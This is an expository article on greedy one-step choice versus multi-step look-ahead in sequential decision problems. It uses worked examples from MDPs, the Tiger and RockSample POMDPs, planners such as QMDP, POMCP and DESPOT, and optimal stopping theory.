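# Greedy one-step choice versus multi-step look-ahead in sequential decisions with sparse rewards

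## Immediate reward, future value and what greedy choice ignores

In a sequential decision problem, a person or machine acts many times, and each action can change what later actions will earn. Operations research, control engineering, statistics and artificial intelligence all study such problems, often under different names. The simplest method, called greedy or myopic choice, is to take the action with the highest expected immediate reward at every turn. The alternative is to look ahead by working out what several actions in a row would earn, then taking the first action of the best plan. Looking ahead requires a model of what each action leads to, and the computation grows steeply with the number of steps, whereas greedy choice requires only an estimate of the next reward. Greedy choice is optimal in some problems but earns almost nothing in others. The cases below start with puzzles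 in which information costs something, then cover stopping problems, radio channels, measurements, options with unknown payoffs, drug screening, video games, inaccurate models and agents built on language models.

### States, rewards and value

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how machines can learn to act from rewards), describes a version in which time runs in steps. At each step, the decision-maker, or agent, observes the state s of the world and chooses an action a. It then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

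One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, running out of battery gives −3, and recharging gives 0. As long as waiting brings in any cans at all, it has a higher expected immediate reward than recharging, so a greedy robot never recharges.

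A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon is the number of decisions that count, which may be unlimited. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward three steps away keeps about 73 per cent of its value. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. In an endless task, discounting also keeps the total finite, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use 1/(1 − γ) to measure how far ahead an agent plans.

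The value V(s) of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward, under the best policy unless another is named. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

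V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, and a state's value is that of its best action. Greedy choice uses only the immediate reward, R(s, a), and ignores the discounted future value.

Solving the equation exactly means solving for every state at once, and backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Most planners therefore compute only part of the future, starting from the current state.

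### Looking k steps ahead

An agent using k-step look-ahead finds the best plan for the next k decisions, ignoring any reward after them, and chooses that plan's first action. Greedy choice is the case k = 1. In receding-horizon planning, the agent plans k steps, takes only the first action, observes the new state, and plans k steps again.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action B gives no reward and leads to three more decisions, the first two with no reward and the last with a reward of 10. A look-ahead of one, two or three steps compares 1 with 0 and picks A, so going from one step to three takes more computation without improving the choice. A four-step look-ahead includes the reward of 10, which is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so the planner picks B.

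The discount factor matters as much as the look-ahead depth. B is worth 10γ³, which is less than A's reward of 1 when γ is below about 0.46 (the cube root of 0.1). If the discount reflects what the decision-maker wants, as with a patient who may not live to see the fourth step, the greedy choice of A is correct. If somebody has lowered γ only to make planning easier, choosing A loses value. The textbook has a similar exercise with two endless loops, one with rewards of 1 then 0 and the other with 0 then 2, where the preference flips at γ = 0.5.

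The search depth a planner needs depends on how long its actions take to have an effect. *Online Planning*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, gives the example of a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With a depth of 10 steps, the system advises the pilot only in the last 10 seconds before a possible collision, which is too late to be safe. A depth of 20 is better, though in some situations an earlier alert would reduce the risk further. Searching beyond 40 steps adds no benefit because no manoeuvre needs that much notice. In some problems, replanning after every step can make up for a shallow search, but it cannot help once the time to act has passed. Deeper search also takes more computation because, in the worst case, a full search tree grows as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power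 of the depth.

Papers use "one step" to mean very different things. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) defines an h-step greedy policy as one that maximises the sum of h discounted rewards plus γʰ times an estimated value of the state reached at the end. Its one-step greedy policy therefore includes an estimate of the whole future, as does the "one-step lookahead" of *Online Planning*. With a perfect estimate, one such step is enough to act optimally. In the corridor, the entrance has a true value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A one-step search of this kind chooses B whenever its estimate of that value is above 1/0.9, about 1.11, so it would still choose correctly with an estimate seven times too low. Here k is the number of rewards summed, and later rewards count as zero unless an estimate is mentioned.

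### When a lead in immediate reward is enough

Greedy choice drops the future term, so it goes wrong only if that term can reverse the ranking of the actions. Let g be the greedy action in state s and a any other. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

Q(s, g) − Q(s, a) = [R(s, g) − R(s, a)] + γ [expected V after g − expected V after a]

Let D be the largest difference in value between any two states that the actions can lead to. Choosing the greedy action g over another action can lower the expected value of the next state by at most D. So if g's immediate reward exceeds every other action's by at least γD, where γ is the discount factor, no other action is better overall.

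In the corridor the lead is 1. Ending the task leaves a value of 0 and entering the corridor leaves 8.1, so γD is 7.29 and the condition correctly fails. It holds when γ is below 0.46. The test is exact here because each action leads to one known state. It is usually too strict, because one action seldom leads with certainty to the best state and the other to the worst. Greedy choice can therefore be right in many problems that fail the test.

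Using the condition requires some estimate of D, which is hard to get without solving the problem. Lefebvre and Durand work with the same quantity taken over all states, which they call the "value-function variation". For rewards between 0 and Rmax, it is at most Rmax/(1 − γ). This bound is loose. For the corridor at γ = 0.9 it gives 100, while the true figure is 10, the difference in value between the state one decision away from the reward and the state where the task has ended. Because no lead in immediate reward can exceed Rmax, the bound alone can never justify greedy choice when γ is above one half, so defending a greedy rule at γ = 0.9 requires some knowledge of the problem's structure.

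The lead that greedy choice needs depends on how much actions affect the next state. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies several structural measures of this effect. One of them, the action variation δ, is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of any two actions in the same state. It runs from 0 (no influence) to 2 (entirely different next states), and it reduces the required lead to γ(δ/2)D. If choosing one action over another changes the next state only one time in twenty, a twentieth of the lead is enough. At δ = 0 any lead is enough, and the agent can treat each decision separately. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions do not affect how later ones turn out. A system that changes what its users come to like does not meet this condition.

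*Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) reached the same conclusion earlier by a different route. It assumes that each reward splits into a part due to the state and a part due to the action, and that the next state depends only on the action. Each state's part of the reward can then be credited to the action that produced that state, which separates the long problem into identical one-shot problems. The one-shot solution must also remain available at every step. A correction in the same journal, *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”*, showed by example that these assumptions need to be somewhat stronger. Sobel's "myopic" rule differs slightly from greedy choice as defined above, because his one-shot problem includes the next state's share of the reward.

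### Rare rewards and late rewards

When every action has an immediate reward of zero, a greedy rule has no basis for choosing between them. Reinforcement learning researchers usually score chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so a greedy player can only break ties until the last move.

Sparse and delayed rewards can both make greedy choice fail, and people often confuse them. A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost all actions and appears only after particular sequences of them. It is delayed when it arrives later than the action that earned it. A salesman who earns a commission on every sale but is paid at the end of the month has a delayed reward but not a sparse one. A safe that opens immediately, but only to one combination in a thousand, gives a sparse reward without delay. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023)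 distinguishes delayed actions, which may cause outcomes very often but later, from sparsity, where actions make little or no difference except in rare instances.

The reward in the corridor can be made sparser without changing the delay. If each of the three decisions after B has ten doors, only one of them right, the reward of 10 still arrives on the fourth decision, but only one in a thousand sequences of doors reaches it. A planner with an exact model still needs to look only four steps ahead, though it has more plans to compare. An agent without a model, which must find the reward by trial and error, may never find it.

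The terms "sparse" and "delayed" have no settled usage. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" for rewards that all come at the end of an episode, and "sparse" for rewards that are neither immediate nor held back until the end. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that adding a positive constant to a sparse reward removes the zeros but adds no useful information, because an agent needs to link its actions to its total reward. In an endless task, the constant raises all values equally. Where actions decide how long the task lasts, adding a constant can change the best choice. For example, subtracting 3 from the reward at every decision in the original corridor, with γ = 0.9, gives A a value of −2 and B a value of about −3, so A becomes the better choice.

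### How an action reaches the future

An action can change later value by changing the state, as when the robot runs down its battery. It can also reveal information or use up a budget of money, time or material. *State variables*, a page by the operations researcher Warren Powell, similarly divides state variables into resources (including money), information and beliefs. If the state includes all of these effects, the Bellman equation treats them in the same way.

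Only differences between actions affect the choice. If every action uses the same amount of a budget, the budget favours none of them and only sets the horizon. The budget affects the choice when actions use different amounts or when the agent can hold back. For example, a greedy agent with one ticket uses it on a show worth 3 today even if tomorrow's show is worth 5.

Information needs more machinery, because it only has worth when something is hidden. In a partially observable problem the agent does not see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state, and keeps a belief b, a probability for each state it might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

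b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a), summed over the old states s

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, the factor in front weights that probability by how well the state fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add to 1.

*Online Belief State Planning*, another chapter of *Algorithms for Decision Making*, has an example with a baby that is either hungry or sated. The agent cannot see which, and starts with a belief of 0.5 that the baby is hungry. It leaves the baby alone for a step, during which a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1, so the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a sated one with probability 0.1. If the baby cries, the belief rises to (0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.44/0.485, about 0.91. If the baby stays quiet, the belief falls to about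 0.21.

MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) include a theorem that an agent gains nothing from remembering its earlier actions and observations if it knows its current belief. The belief can therefore serve as the state, and the Bellman equation still applies, with the immediate reward averaged over the belief.

The reward is −10 for each step the baby is hungry, with a further −5 for feeding and −0.5 for singing. At the starting belief, the expected immediate rewards are −5 for ignoring the baby, −5.5 for singing and −10 for feeding, so greedy choice ignores it. A two-step look-ahead at γ = 0.9 still narrowly favors ignoring, at −9.95 against −10 for feeding. With three steps, feeding is clearly better, at −10.81 against −13.35 for ignoring. The textbook's calculation looks two steps ahead and adds an estimate of the value after that, which is enough to make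 feeding the best action, at −12.89. Ignoring comes last at −15.53, just behind singing at −15.50. Singing doesn't reduce the baby's hunger, but it gives a clearer signal, since a baby that cries through the song is certainly hungry.

Control engineers call a problem dual control when its inputs both affect the cost and reveal information. In the setting of *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026), the input that would be best if the current estimate were true also minimises the immediate cost. It may still not be optimal, because the expected later cost depends on what the input reveals. Classical results guarantee that it is optimal, in certain classes of problem, when the distribution of the estimation error does not depend on past inputs. Every input then leaves the agent equally uncertain, so differences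 in information do not affect the choice.

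## The Tiger and RockSample problems: paying for information before acting

The hungry baby problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In two other POMDPs, Tiger and RockSample, the agent has to spend money or time on observations before it can earn much.

### Tiger: a greedy rule that is also the best rule

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the best-known small POMDP, in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. Listening does not move the tiger, but opening either door starts a new round with the tiger behind a random door. The calculations below start with the tiger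 equally likely to be behind either door and use a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

Under Bayes' rule, one growl from the left and one from the right cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than from the other. Each extra growl from one side multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

| Margin | Probability that the tiger is on the favoured side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
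|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

A greedy agent compares the last column with −1, the reward for listening. It listens at margins of 0 and 1 and opens a door at a margin of 2. This matches the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, in which the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

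The value of this policy follows from three Bellman equations, one for each margin:

V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀

The probability that a second growl agrees with the first is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The solution is V₀ ≈ 19.4, V₁ ≈ 21.4 and V₂ ≈ 25.1. For comparison, an agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 at every step, for a value of 200. An agent that always listened would have a value of −20.

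The greedy agent ignores how hearing a growl could help it later. It listens at even odds only because the immediate reward of −1 is better than the expected −45 for opening a door. Future rewards also favor listening. The value of a belief is lowest at even odds, and opening a door always resets the belief to even odds, while listening never leaves the agent less informed than it would be there. So whenever listening has the highest immediate reward, it is also the best action overall.

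The remaining question is when the greedy agent opens a door. At a margin of 2, opening gives 7.7 more immediate reward than listening (6.7 against −1), but listening has 7.0 more discounted future value. The greedy choice to open is therefore correct, but only by 0.7.

Less accurate hearing reverses this. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved the problem with 65 per cent accuracy, where the best policy waits for a margin of 5. A greedy agent opens at a margin of 4, because the expected reward there is about +1.5. At γ = 0.95, the greedy policy is worth about −16.6, compared with −13.8 for waiting for a margin of 5.

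### Why a longer look-ahead can do worse on Tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues also solved the undiscounted problem with only a few decisions left. With one decision left, the agent should listen if its belief is between 0.10 and 0.90, and open a door otherwise. With two or three left, it should always listen, however sure it is. If it opened a door with two decisions left, it would face the last one at even odds, where its best choice is to listen and take the penalty. It does better to listen first and open a door at the end.

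This is correct for a game that is about to finish, but it causes trouble in receding-horizon planning, where the end of the window is only a computational convenience. A two-step planner with no discounting never opens a door, because at every turn it is better to open one at the last step of the window. With γ = 0.95, delay reduces the value of opening enough that the planner eventually does so, but at a margin of 3, one agreeing growl later than the best policy, and its value falls from 19.4 to 16.3. A three-step planner does the same, a four-step planner opens at a margin of 2, and a five-step planner opens at 3 again. The result depends on how many complete rounds fit into the window.

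The extra listening would be right if the game ended after one round. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, use an undiscounted version of Tiger that ends when the agent opens a door. Waiting for a margin of 3 takes 4.2 listens on average and earns about 5.2, while the greedy rule stops at a margin of 2 and earns about 4.0. Their six-step planner listened 4.28 times per episode and earned 5.15. In the repeating game, each additional listen also delays every later round, and a short planning window leaves out most of the resulting loss.

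Their "myopic" agent compares opening a door now with listening once and then being forced to open one. At a belief of 0.85, opening at once is worth −6.5, while listening again before opening is worth −7.5. The agent therefore listened once and opened, chose the right door 84.6 per cent of the time, and earned −7.98. The greedy rule defined here compares only immediate rewards, so it would have kept listening, because −1 is better than −6.5.

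### A free "wait" action

In the original Tiger problem, the agent must either listen, for a reward of −1, or open a door. Suppose it can also wait, which gives a reward of 0, reveals nothing and leaves the tiger where it is. The optimal policy does not change, because waiting only delays an expected return of 19.4. The greedy agent, however, now waits forever because it prefers a reward of 0 to −1.

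A two-step look-ahead also waits. After one growl, the belief is 0.85, but opening a door beats waiting only when the belief is above 100/110, or about 0.91. The agent would therefore wait after hearing either growl, so a two-step plan that begins by listening is worth −1, while waiting twice is worth 0.

With three steps, the agent can listen, listen again, and open a door if the growls agree. If they disagree it can wait. The second growl agrees with probability 0.745, and opening is then worth 6.68. At γ = 0.95 the plan is worth

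−1 + 0.95 × (−1 + 0.95 × 0.745 × 6.68) ≈ +2.5

This is more than the 0 for waiting, so the agent listens.

The three-step planner is still not optimal. At a belief of 0.97, it assigns opening a value of 6.7, because the two steps left after opening are too few to earn anything in the next round. It assigns listening once more a value of 7.0, because another growl either raises the expected reward for opening to 9.4 or warns the agent not to open yet. The planner therefore listens, although the best policy would open. With four steps, it can plan a whole new round after the door opens, and it makes the best choice.

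| Steps of look-ahead | Value in the original Tiger | Value with a free "wait" action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 19.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Best policy | 19.4 | 19.4 |

The two problems have the same hidden state, sensor and best policy, and differ only in whether doing nothing is penalized. In most practical problems, doing nothing carries little or no penalty. For example, an investor can hold cash, a doctor can send a patient home and a robot can stand still. The original Tiger is therefore an unusually easy test of greedy choice.

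### RockSample: a sensor that pays nothing

Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 as a larger test for POMDP planners. A rover moves around a square grid containing rocks whose positions it knows. Each rock is either good or bad, with a 50 per cent chance of being good in the original version (*Multi-Environment POMDPs*, 2025). Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10 and turns the rock bad, while sampling a bad rock gives a reward of −10. The rover can leave through the right-hand edge, which ends the task and usually gives another 10.

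The rover can also check any rock from a distance. In the usual formula, a reading is correct with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/d₀)), where d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is a sensor constant. With d₀ = 20, a reading is always correct when the rover is on the rock, about 92 per cent accurate from five cells away and 75 per cent accurate from twenty.

At the start, every move and every check has an immediate reward of 0. Sampling an unchecked rock also has an expected reward of 0, because +10 and −10 are equally likely. A greedy rover's options are therefore all tied. It will leave if it happens to reach the right-hand edge, and it will sample a rock it knows is probably good, but it has no reason to go to a rock or check one.

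Checking has no direct penalty, but it uses up a step, and with γ = 0.95 each step of delay reduces the value of all later rewards by 5 per cent. If the rover has about 20 points still to earn, a check reduces that by about 1 point, which is close to the penalty for listening in Tiger. The benefit can be larger, because a perfect reading lets the rover sample only if the rock is good, which raises the expected reward for that rock from 0 to 5. If the rock is m moves away, the shortest plan with a positive expected reward takes m moves, one check and one sample, so the planner has to look at least m + 2 steps ahead.

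An exhaustive search to that depth usually takes too much computation. With 15 rocks, the rover has 15 checks with two possible readings each, four moves and one sampling action, which makes up to 35 branches per step. To justify going to a rock four moves away, the planner must look six steps ahead, which means searching up to about 1.8 billion paths.

### QMDP: planning as if the uncertainty were about to vanish

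QMDP is a popular shortcut that avoids searching over beliefs. MIT's lecture slides describe it as assuming that the state will become visible after the next step. The planner first solves the ordinary MDP, in which the state is always visible, to get a Q-value for each action in each state. It then averages each action's Q-values across states, weighted by its current belief, and takes the action with the highest average.

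On the original Tiger problem, QMDP makes the same choices as a greedy policy. It assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is from the next step onward, which makes the future worth 200 whatever the agent does now. This adds 0.95 × 200 = 190 to the value of every action, so only the immediate rewards determine the choice. At even odds QMDP listens, but it values listening at 189, about ten times the true value of 19.4. If a free "wait" action is added, QMDP values it at 190 and waits forever, because it always assumes that the tiger's location will be known at the next step.

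The slides also describe a cruder shortcut, which treats the most likely state as certain. It opens a door immediately at even odds, so it faces the same odds in every round and loses 45 points per round on average. QMDP at least avoids large risks, but it never gives up reward to gather information, because it expects to get that information without doing so.

In RockSample, QMDP values checking any rock the same as standing still for one step. Suppose the rover is in the last column, on top of a rock with a 50 per cent chance of being good, and the other rocks are all known to be bad. Leaving is worth 10, and sampling and then leaving is worth 9.5. QMDP values standing still at about 14.0, because it assumes that the rover will know the rock's quality on the next step. The rover can stand still only by checking a rock. If it checks the rock it is standing on, it learns that rock's quality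 and can then decide whether to sample it. But QMDP also gives a value of 14.0 to checking a rock already known to be bad. If the rover breaks the tie by checking one of those, it learns nothing and faces the same tie on the next step.

A third puzzle in the slides, called Fortune or Ruin, removes this lucky escape. The robot is in a corridor that ends in a T-junction, with a reward of 100 in one arm and a penalty of 100 in the other. A map at the far end of the corridor shows which arm holds the reward. Under QMDP, the robot has no reason to walk to the map, because it expects to know the answer anyway. It goes to the junction and stays nearby, because entering either arm is worth 0 on average, while waiting always seems to lead to 100 a little later.

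QMDP is still useful as an upper bound. An agent that must infer the state from noisy observations can do no better than one that is told the state, so the true value of a belief is never higher than QMDP's estimate. A search can therefore discard any branch whose upper bound is below the value of the best plan found so far.

### POMCP and DESPOT: searching by simulation

Planners for large POMDPs usually sample possible futures instead of listing them all. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles. For each simulation, it draws one particle and treats it as the true state. It then works down a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations. At a node with history h it takes the action that maximises

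Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

Here Q(h, a) is the average return so far from action a, N(h) counts the visits to the node, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried a there, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions the search has tried less often. When a simulation reaches a new node, the planner estimates the remaining return with a rollout, in which a simple default policy, often random, acts until a depth limit. It then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes the real result and continues from the matching branch of the tree.

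*Online Belief State Planning* notes that this method converges to the optimal action with enough simulations. With a limited number of simulations, it has the same weakness as a shallow look-ahead. If no simulation finds a reward, every average is zero and the search divides its simulations evenly among the actions. In *Information-guided Planning*, do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues (2023) report that planners based on POMCP often struggle when rewards are rare or lie beyond the planning horizon. They changed the formula so that the search also favours actions whose observations are hard to predict. This raised average rewards by up to ten times on five benchmarks.

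The default rollout policy also matters, because an observation has value only if the agent later uses it. In Cooper and Velasquez's one-shot Tiger, POMCP used rollouts that listened at random and, with a 30 per cent chance at each step, opened the better door. With 1,000 simulations per decision, it listened only 1.67 times on average, opened the right door in 89.3 per cent of episodes and earned −3.42, whereas the pure greedy rule would earn about +4.0. Raising the simulations to 5,000 did not help.

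DESPOT, which Adhiraj Somani and colleagues introduced in 2013, reduces the number of branches in a different way. It fixes a set of scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and the random numbers that determine the outcomes of later actions. Within a scenario, the same sequence of actions always leads to the same observations. With three possible observations per step, a ten-step sequence of actions could produce 59,049 sequences of observations, but with 100 scenarios DESPOT follows at most 100 of them. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each belief in the tree and concentrates its search where the gap between them is large.

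Bounds on reward can be a poor guide for search when an agent needs many observations before it can act well. Eck and Soh (2014), in *Online Heuristic Planning for Highly Uncertain Domains*, point out that in such problems the gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide almost everywhere, so the candidate plans look alike. Their planner can first favour beliefs with less uncertainty and switch to reward bounds later. In complex problems with high uncertainty, it found a successful policy more than ten times faster than planners guided only by reward bounds. In simpler problems, it did about as well.

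### Published scores on the same grids

Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, compared five planners on two sizes of RockSample, with γ = 0.95 and at most 100 steps. Their planner, BETS, uses neural networks to represent beliefs, suggest actions and estimate values. BetaZero is an earlier planner with learned policy and value networks. Like DESPOT, AdaOPS searches sampled scenarios between two bounds. POMCPOW extends POMCP to problems with very many possible observations, but the RockSample settings placed no real limit on observations, so it worked much as POMCP does. The last row of the table is a simple calculation of what the rover would earn by driving straight from the left-hand edge to an exit worth 10.

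| Planner | 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 20 × 20 grid, 20 rocks |
|---|---|---|
| AdaOPS | 21.45 | 10.77 |
| BETS | 20.78 | 14.97 |
| BETS, policy network without search | 20.65 | 13.91 |
| BetaZero | 19.79 | 11.30 |
| DESPOT | 19.45 | 0.28 |
| POMCPOW | 11.45 | 4.33 |
| Driving straight to the exit | 4.9 | 3.8 |

Every planner that searched had 600 simulations per decision. AdaOPS and DESPOT could search up to 90 steps ahead, while BetaZero was limited to 15 steps on the smaller grid and 4 on the larger one. On one Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card, BETS took 0.46 seconds per decision with 200 simulations on the smaller grid. Time grows roughly in proportion to the number of simulations, so 600 would take about 1.4 seconds.

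QMDP appears in this comparison only as the upper bound for AdaOPS and DESPOT, where it makes a large difference. Computing it requires solving the fully visible problem, which has about 7 million states on the smaller grid and 419 million on the larger one. Solinas and colleagues found the larger calculation infeasible, so they gave both planners a fixed upper bound on that grid. DESPOT then scored 0.28, less than a rover that ignored every rock and left. The harder grid and the much looser bound can explain this drop, but the permitted depth cannot, because the limit was 90 steps on both grids.

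The policy network alone, without looking ahead, chooses an action in 2.8 milliseconds on the smaller grid and scores only 0.13 points less than the full search. On the larger grid it scores about 1 point less and still beats every other planner. The network learned from the results of many earlier searches, so the look-ahead took place during training and its choices are not greedy in the sense used here.

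*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) instead reports results at fixed times per decision. Its planner, VOPP, controlled two rovers together on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks, which gives 625 joint actions. Over 200 trials at each setting, it clearly beat POMCP and a parallel version of DESPOT at every planning time from 0.01 to 1 second per step. Its rovers tended to collect more good rocks before leaving.

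### How much of the gap comes from sensing

Solinas and colleagues' scores do not isolate the value of sensing, because the planners also differ in how they search, track beliefs and estimate later rewards. The researchers attribute most of BetaZero's shortfall on the larger grid to its belief tracking. Twenty rocks allow about a million combinations of good and bad, and BetaZero's particles covered few of them. As the rover eliminated combinations, the surviving particles became copies of one another. A planner can then check the right rocks and still end up with the wrong probabilities.

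POMCPOW's low score on the smaller grid is more closely tied to sensing. It estimated the future beyond its search tree by assuming that the rover would drive straight to the exit. Such a rover never samples anything, so a check has no value in the search unless the tree also includes the sampling that follows. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) gives further evidence that the choice of simulated actions matters. Plain POMCP did much worse on RockSample than versions guided by handwritten rules or by action sequences learned from earlier runs.

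Cooper and Velasquez ran a cleaner test, comparing planners that used the same tree search and beliefs and differed only in a bonus for information. The bonus is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, the planner scored 11.75 without the bonus and 19.57 with it. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table above because every action in their version has a penalty of 0.5.

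The difference comes from the number of good rocks collected. The rover collected 0.45 good rocks per episode without the bonus and 2.15 with it, and sampled only 0.05 bad rocks in both cases. The planner without the bonus was therefore mostly leaving the rocks alone, rather than guessing badly. The 1.7 extra good rocks were worth 17 points, but the additional moves and checks reduced that gain by about 9. A scripted rover that sampled every rock without checking scored −7.09.

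The bonus gives an immediate reward for information. An unchecked rock has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perfect reading reduces it to 0. The resulting bonus of 0.69 exceeds the 0.5 penalty for checking, so even a greedy agent would have a reason to check. The reading has to be at least 95 per cent accurate for the bonus alone to offset the penalty. For weaker readings, the planner must also count some of the later reward.

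The bonus also changes the objective, so it can lead to too much checking. On the 7 × 7 grid with four rocks, multiplying the bonus by five lowered the score to 13.47, below the 14.39 that the planner scored with no bonus. With eight rocks, the same larger bonus gave the best score, 20.82. In a two-state task with rewards of only +1 and −1, the standard bonus reduced the score from 0.49 to 0.39. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks, where the search could look only two steps ahead, planners with and without the standard bonus both scored 13.64 by checking the nearest rock, sampling it if it was good and leaving.

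In LightDark, another problem that Solinas and colleagues used, the agent has to move to get information. It travels along a line without seeing its own position, and must stop within one unit of the origin to earn a reward. Its readings are accurate only near a light, and it usually starts between the origin and the light. The three planners without learned components earned between 61 and 82 per cent of the best score when the light was at position 5, but none earned more than 22 per cent when it was at position 10. The noise and the rewards also differ between the two versions, so distance may not be the only cause. But a longer detour to the light means more steps before the agent can use the information to earn the reward, so the planner has to look further ahead or better estimate what lies beyond its look-ahead.

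## Deciding when to stop: problems a one-stage look-ahead solves exactly

The one-round version of Tiger, in which the agent listens as often as it likes and then opens one door, is a stopping problem. At each stage, the decision-maker either stops and collects a reward, or continues and makes another observation. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives hiring a secretary, replacing a machine and ending a statistical test as examples. In many stopping problems, a simple comparison at each stage is enough to find the best rule.

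### Looking one stage ahead

Let Yₙ be the expected reward for stopping at stage n, given the observations so far. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, defines the one-stage look-ahead rule as stopping at the first stage where

Yₙ ≥ E(Yₙ₊₁)

The right-hand side is the expected reward, given the same observations, for continuing one stage and then stopping whatever happens. A tie means stopping.

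This rule, which the literature often calls myopic, looks one decision further than greedy choice does. One of Ferguson's examples is a burglar who keeps everything he has stolen if he retires before the police catch him and loses it all otherwise. Suppose each burglary succeeds with probability 0.9 and adds $1,000 to his haul. The haul counts as a reward only when he retires, so a greedy burglar retires after one success at the latest, and his expected reward is at most $900. Under the one-stage rule, a burglar with a haul of H compares H with 0.9 × (H + 1,000) and continues until H reaches $9,000. He therefore retires after nine successes, and his expected reward is 0.9⁹ × 9,000, or about $3,487, which is the most any rule can achieve.

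A k-stage look-ahead rule finds the best plan that ends within k more stages, and stops if that plan stops now. Such a rule can err only by stopping too early. When it continues, it has found a plan that beats stopping now, so continuing is correct. When it stops, a plan longer than k stages may be better. Ferguson points out that a decision-maker can therefore save computation by using the one-stage rule until that rule would stop, and only then checking two stages ahead.

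### The monotone case

Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, identified a condition under which the decision to stop is also correct. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the one-stage comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever is observed. If Aₙ is the event that Yₙ ≥ E(Yₙ₊₁), this means A₀ ⊂ A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ …. The burglar's problem is monotone because his haul never shrinks while he is free.

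The proof works backwards from the last stage. Suppose the decision-maker must stop by stage J, and the one-stage comparison favours stopping at some earlier stage n. Because the problem is monotone, the comparison also favours stopping at every later stage up to J − 1. Let Vₘ be the value of the best rule from stage m onward.

- At stage J, stopping is the only option, so V_J = Y_J.
- At stage J − 1, continuing is worth E(Y_J), which is no more than Y_{J−1}. So V_{J−1} = Y_{J−1}.
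- At stage J − 2, continuing is worth E(V_{J−1}), which equals E(Y_{J−1}) by the previous step. This is no more than Y_{J−2}, so V_{J−2} = Y_{J−2}.

Repeating the step back to stage n gives Vₙ = Yₙ, so stopping at n is optimal. Continuing is also correct whenever it does better in the one-stage comparison, so the one-stage rule is optimal.

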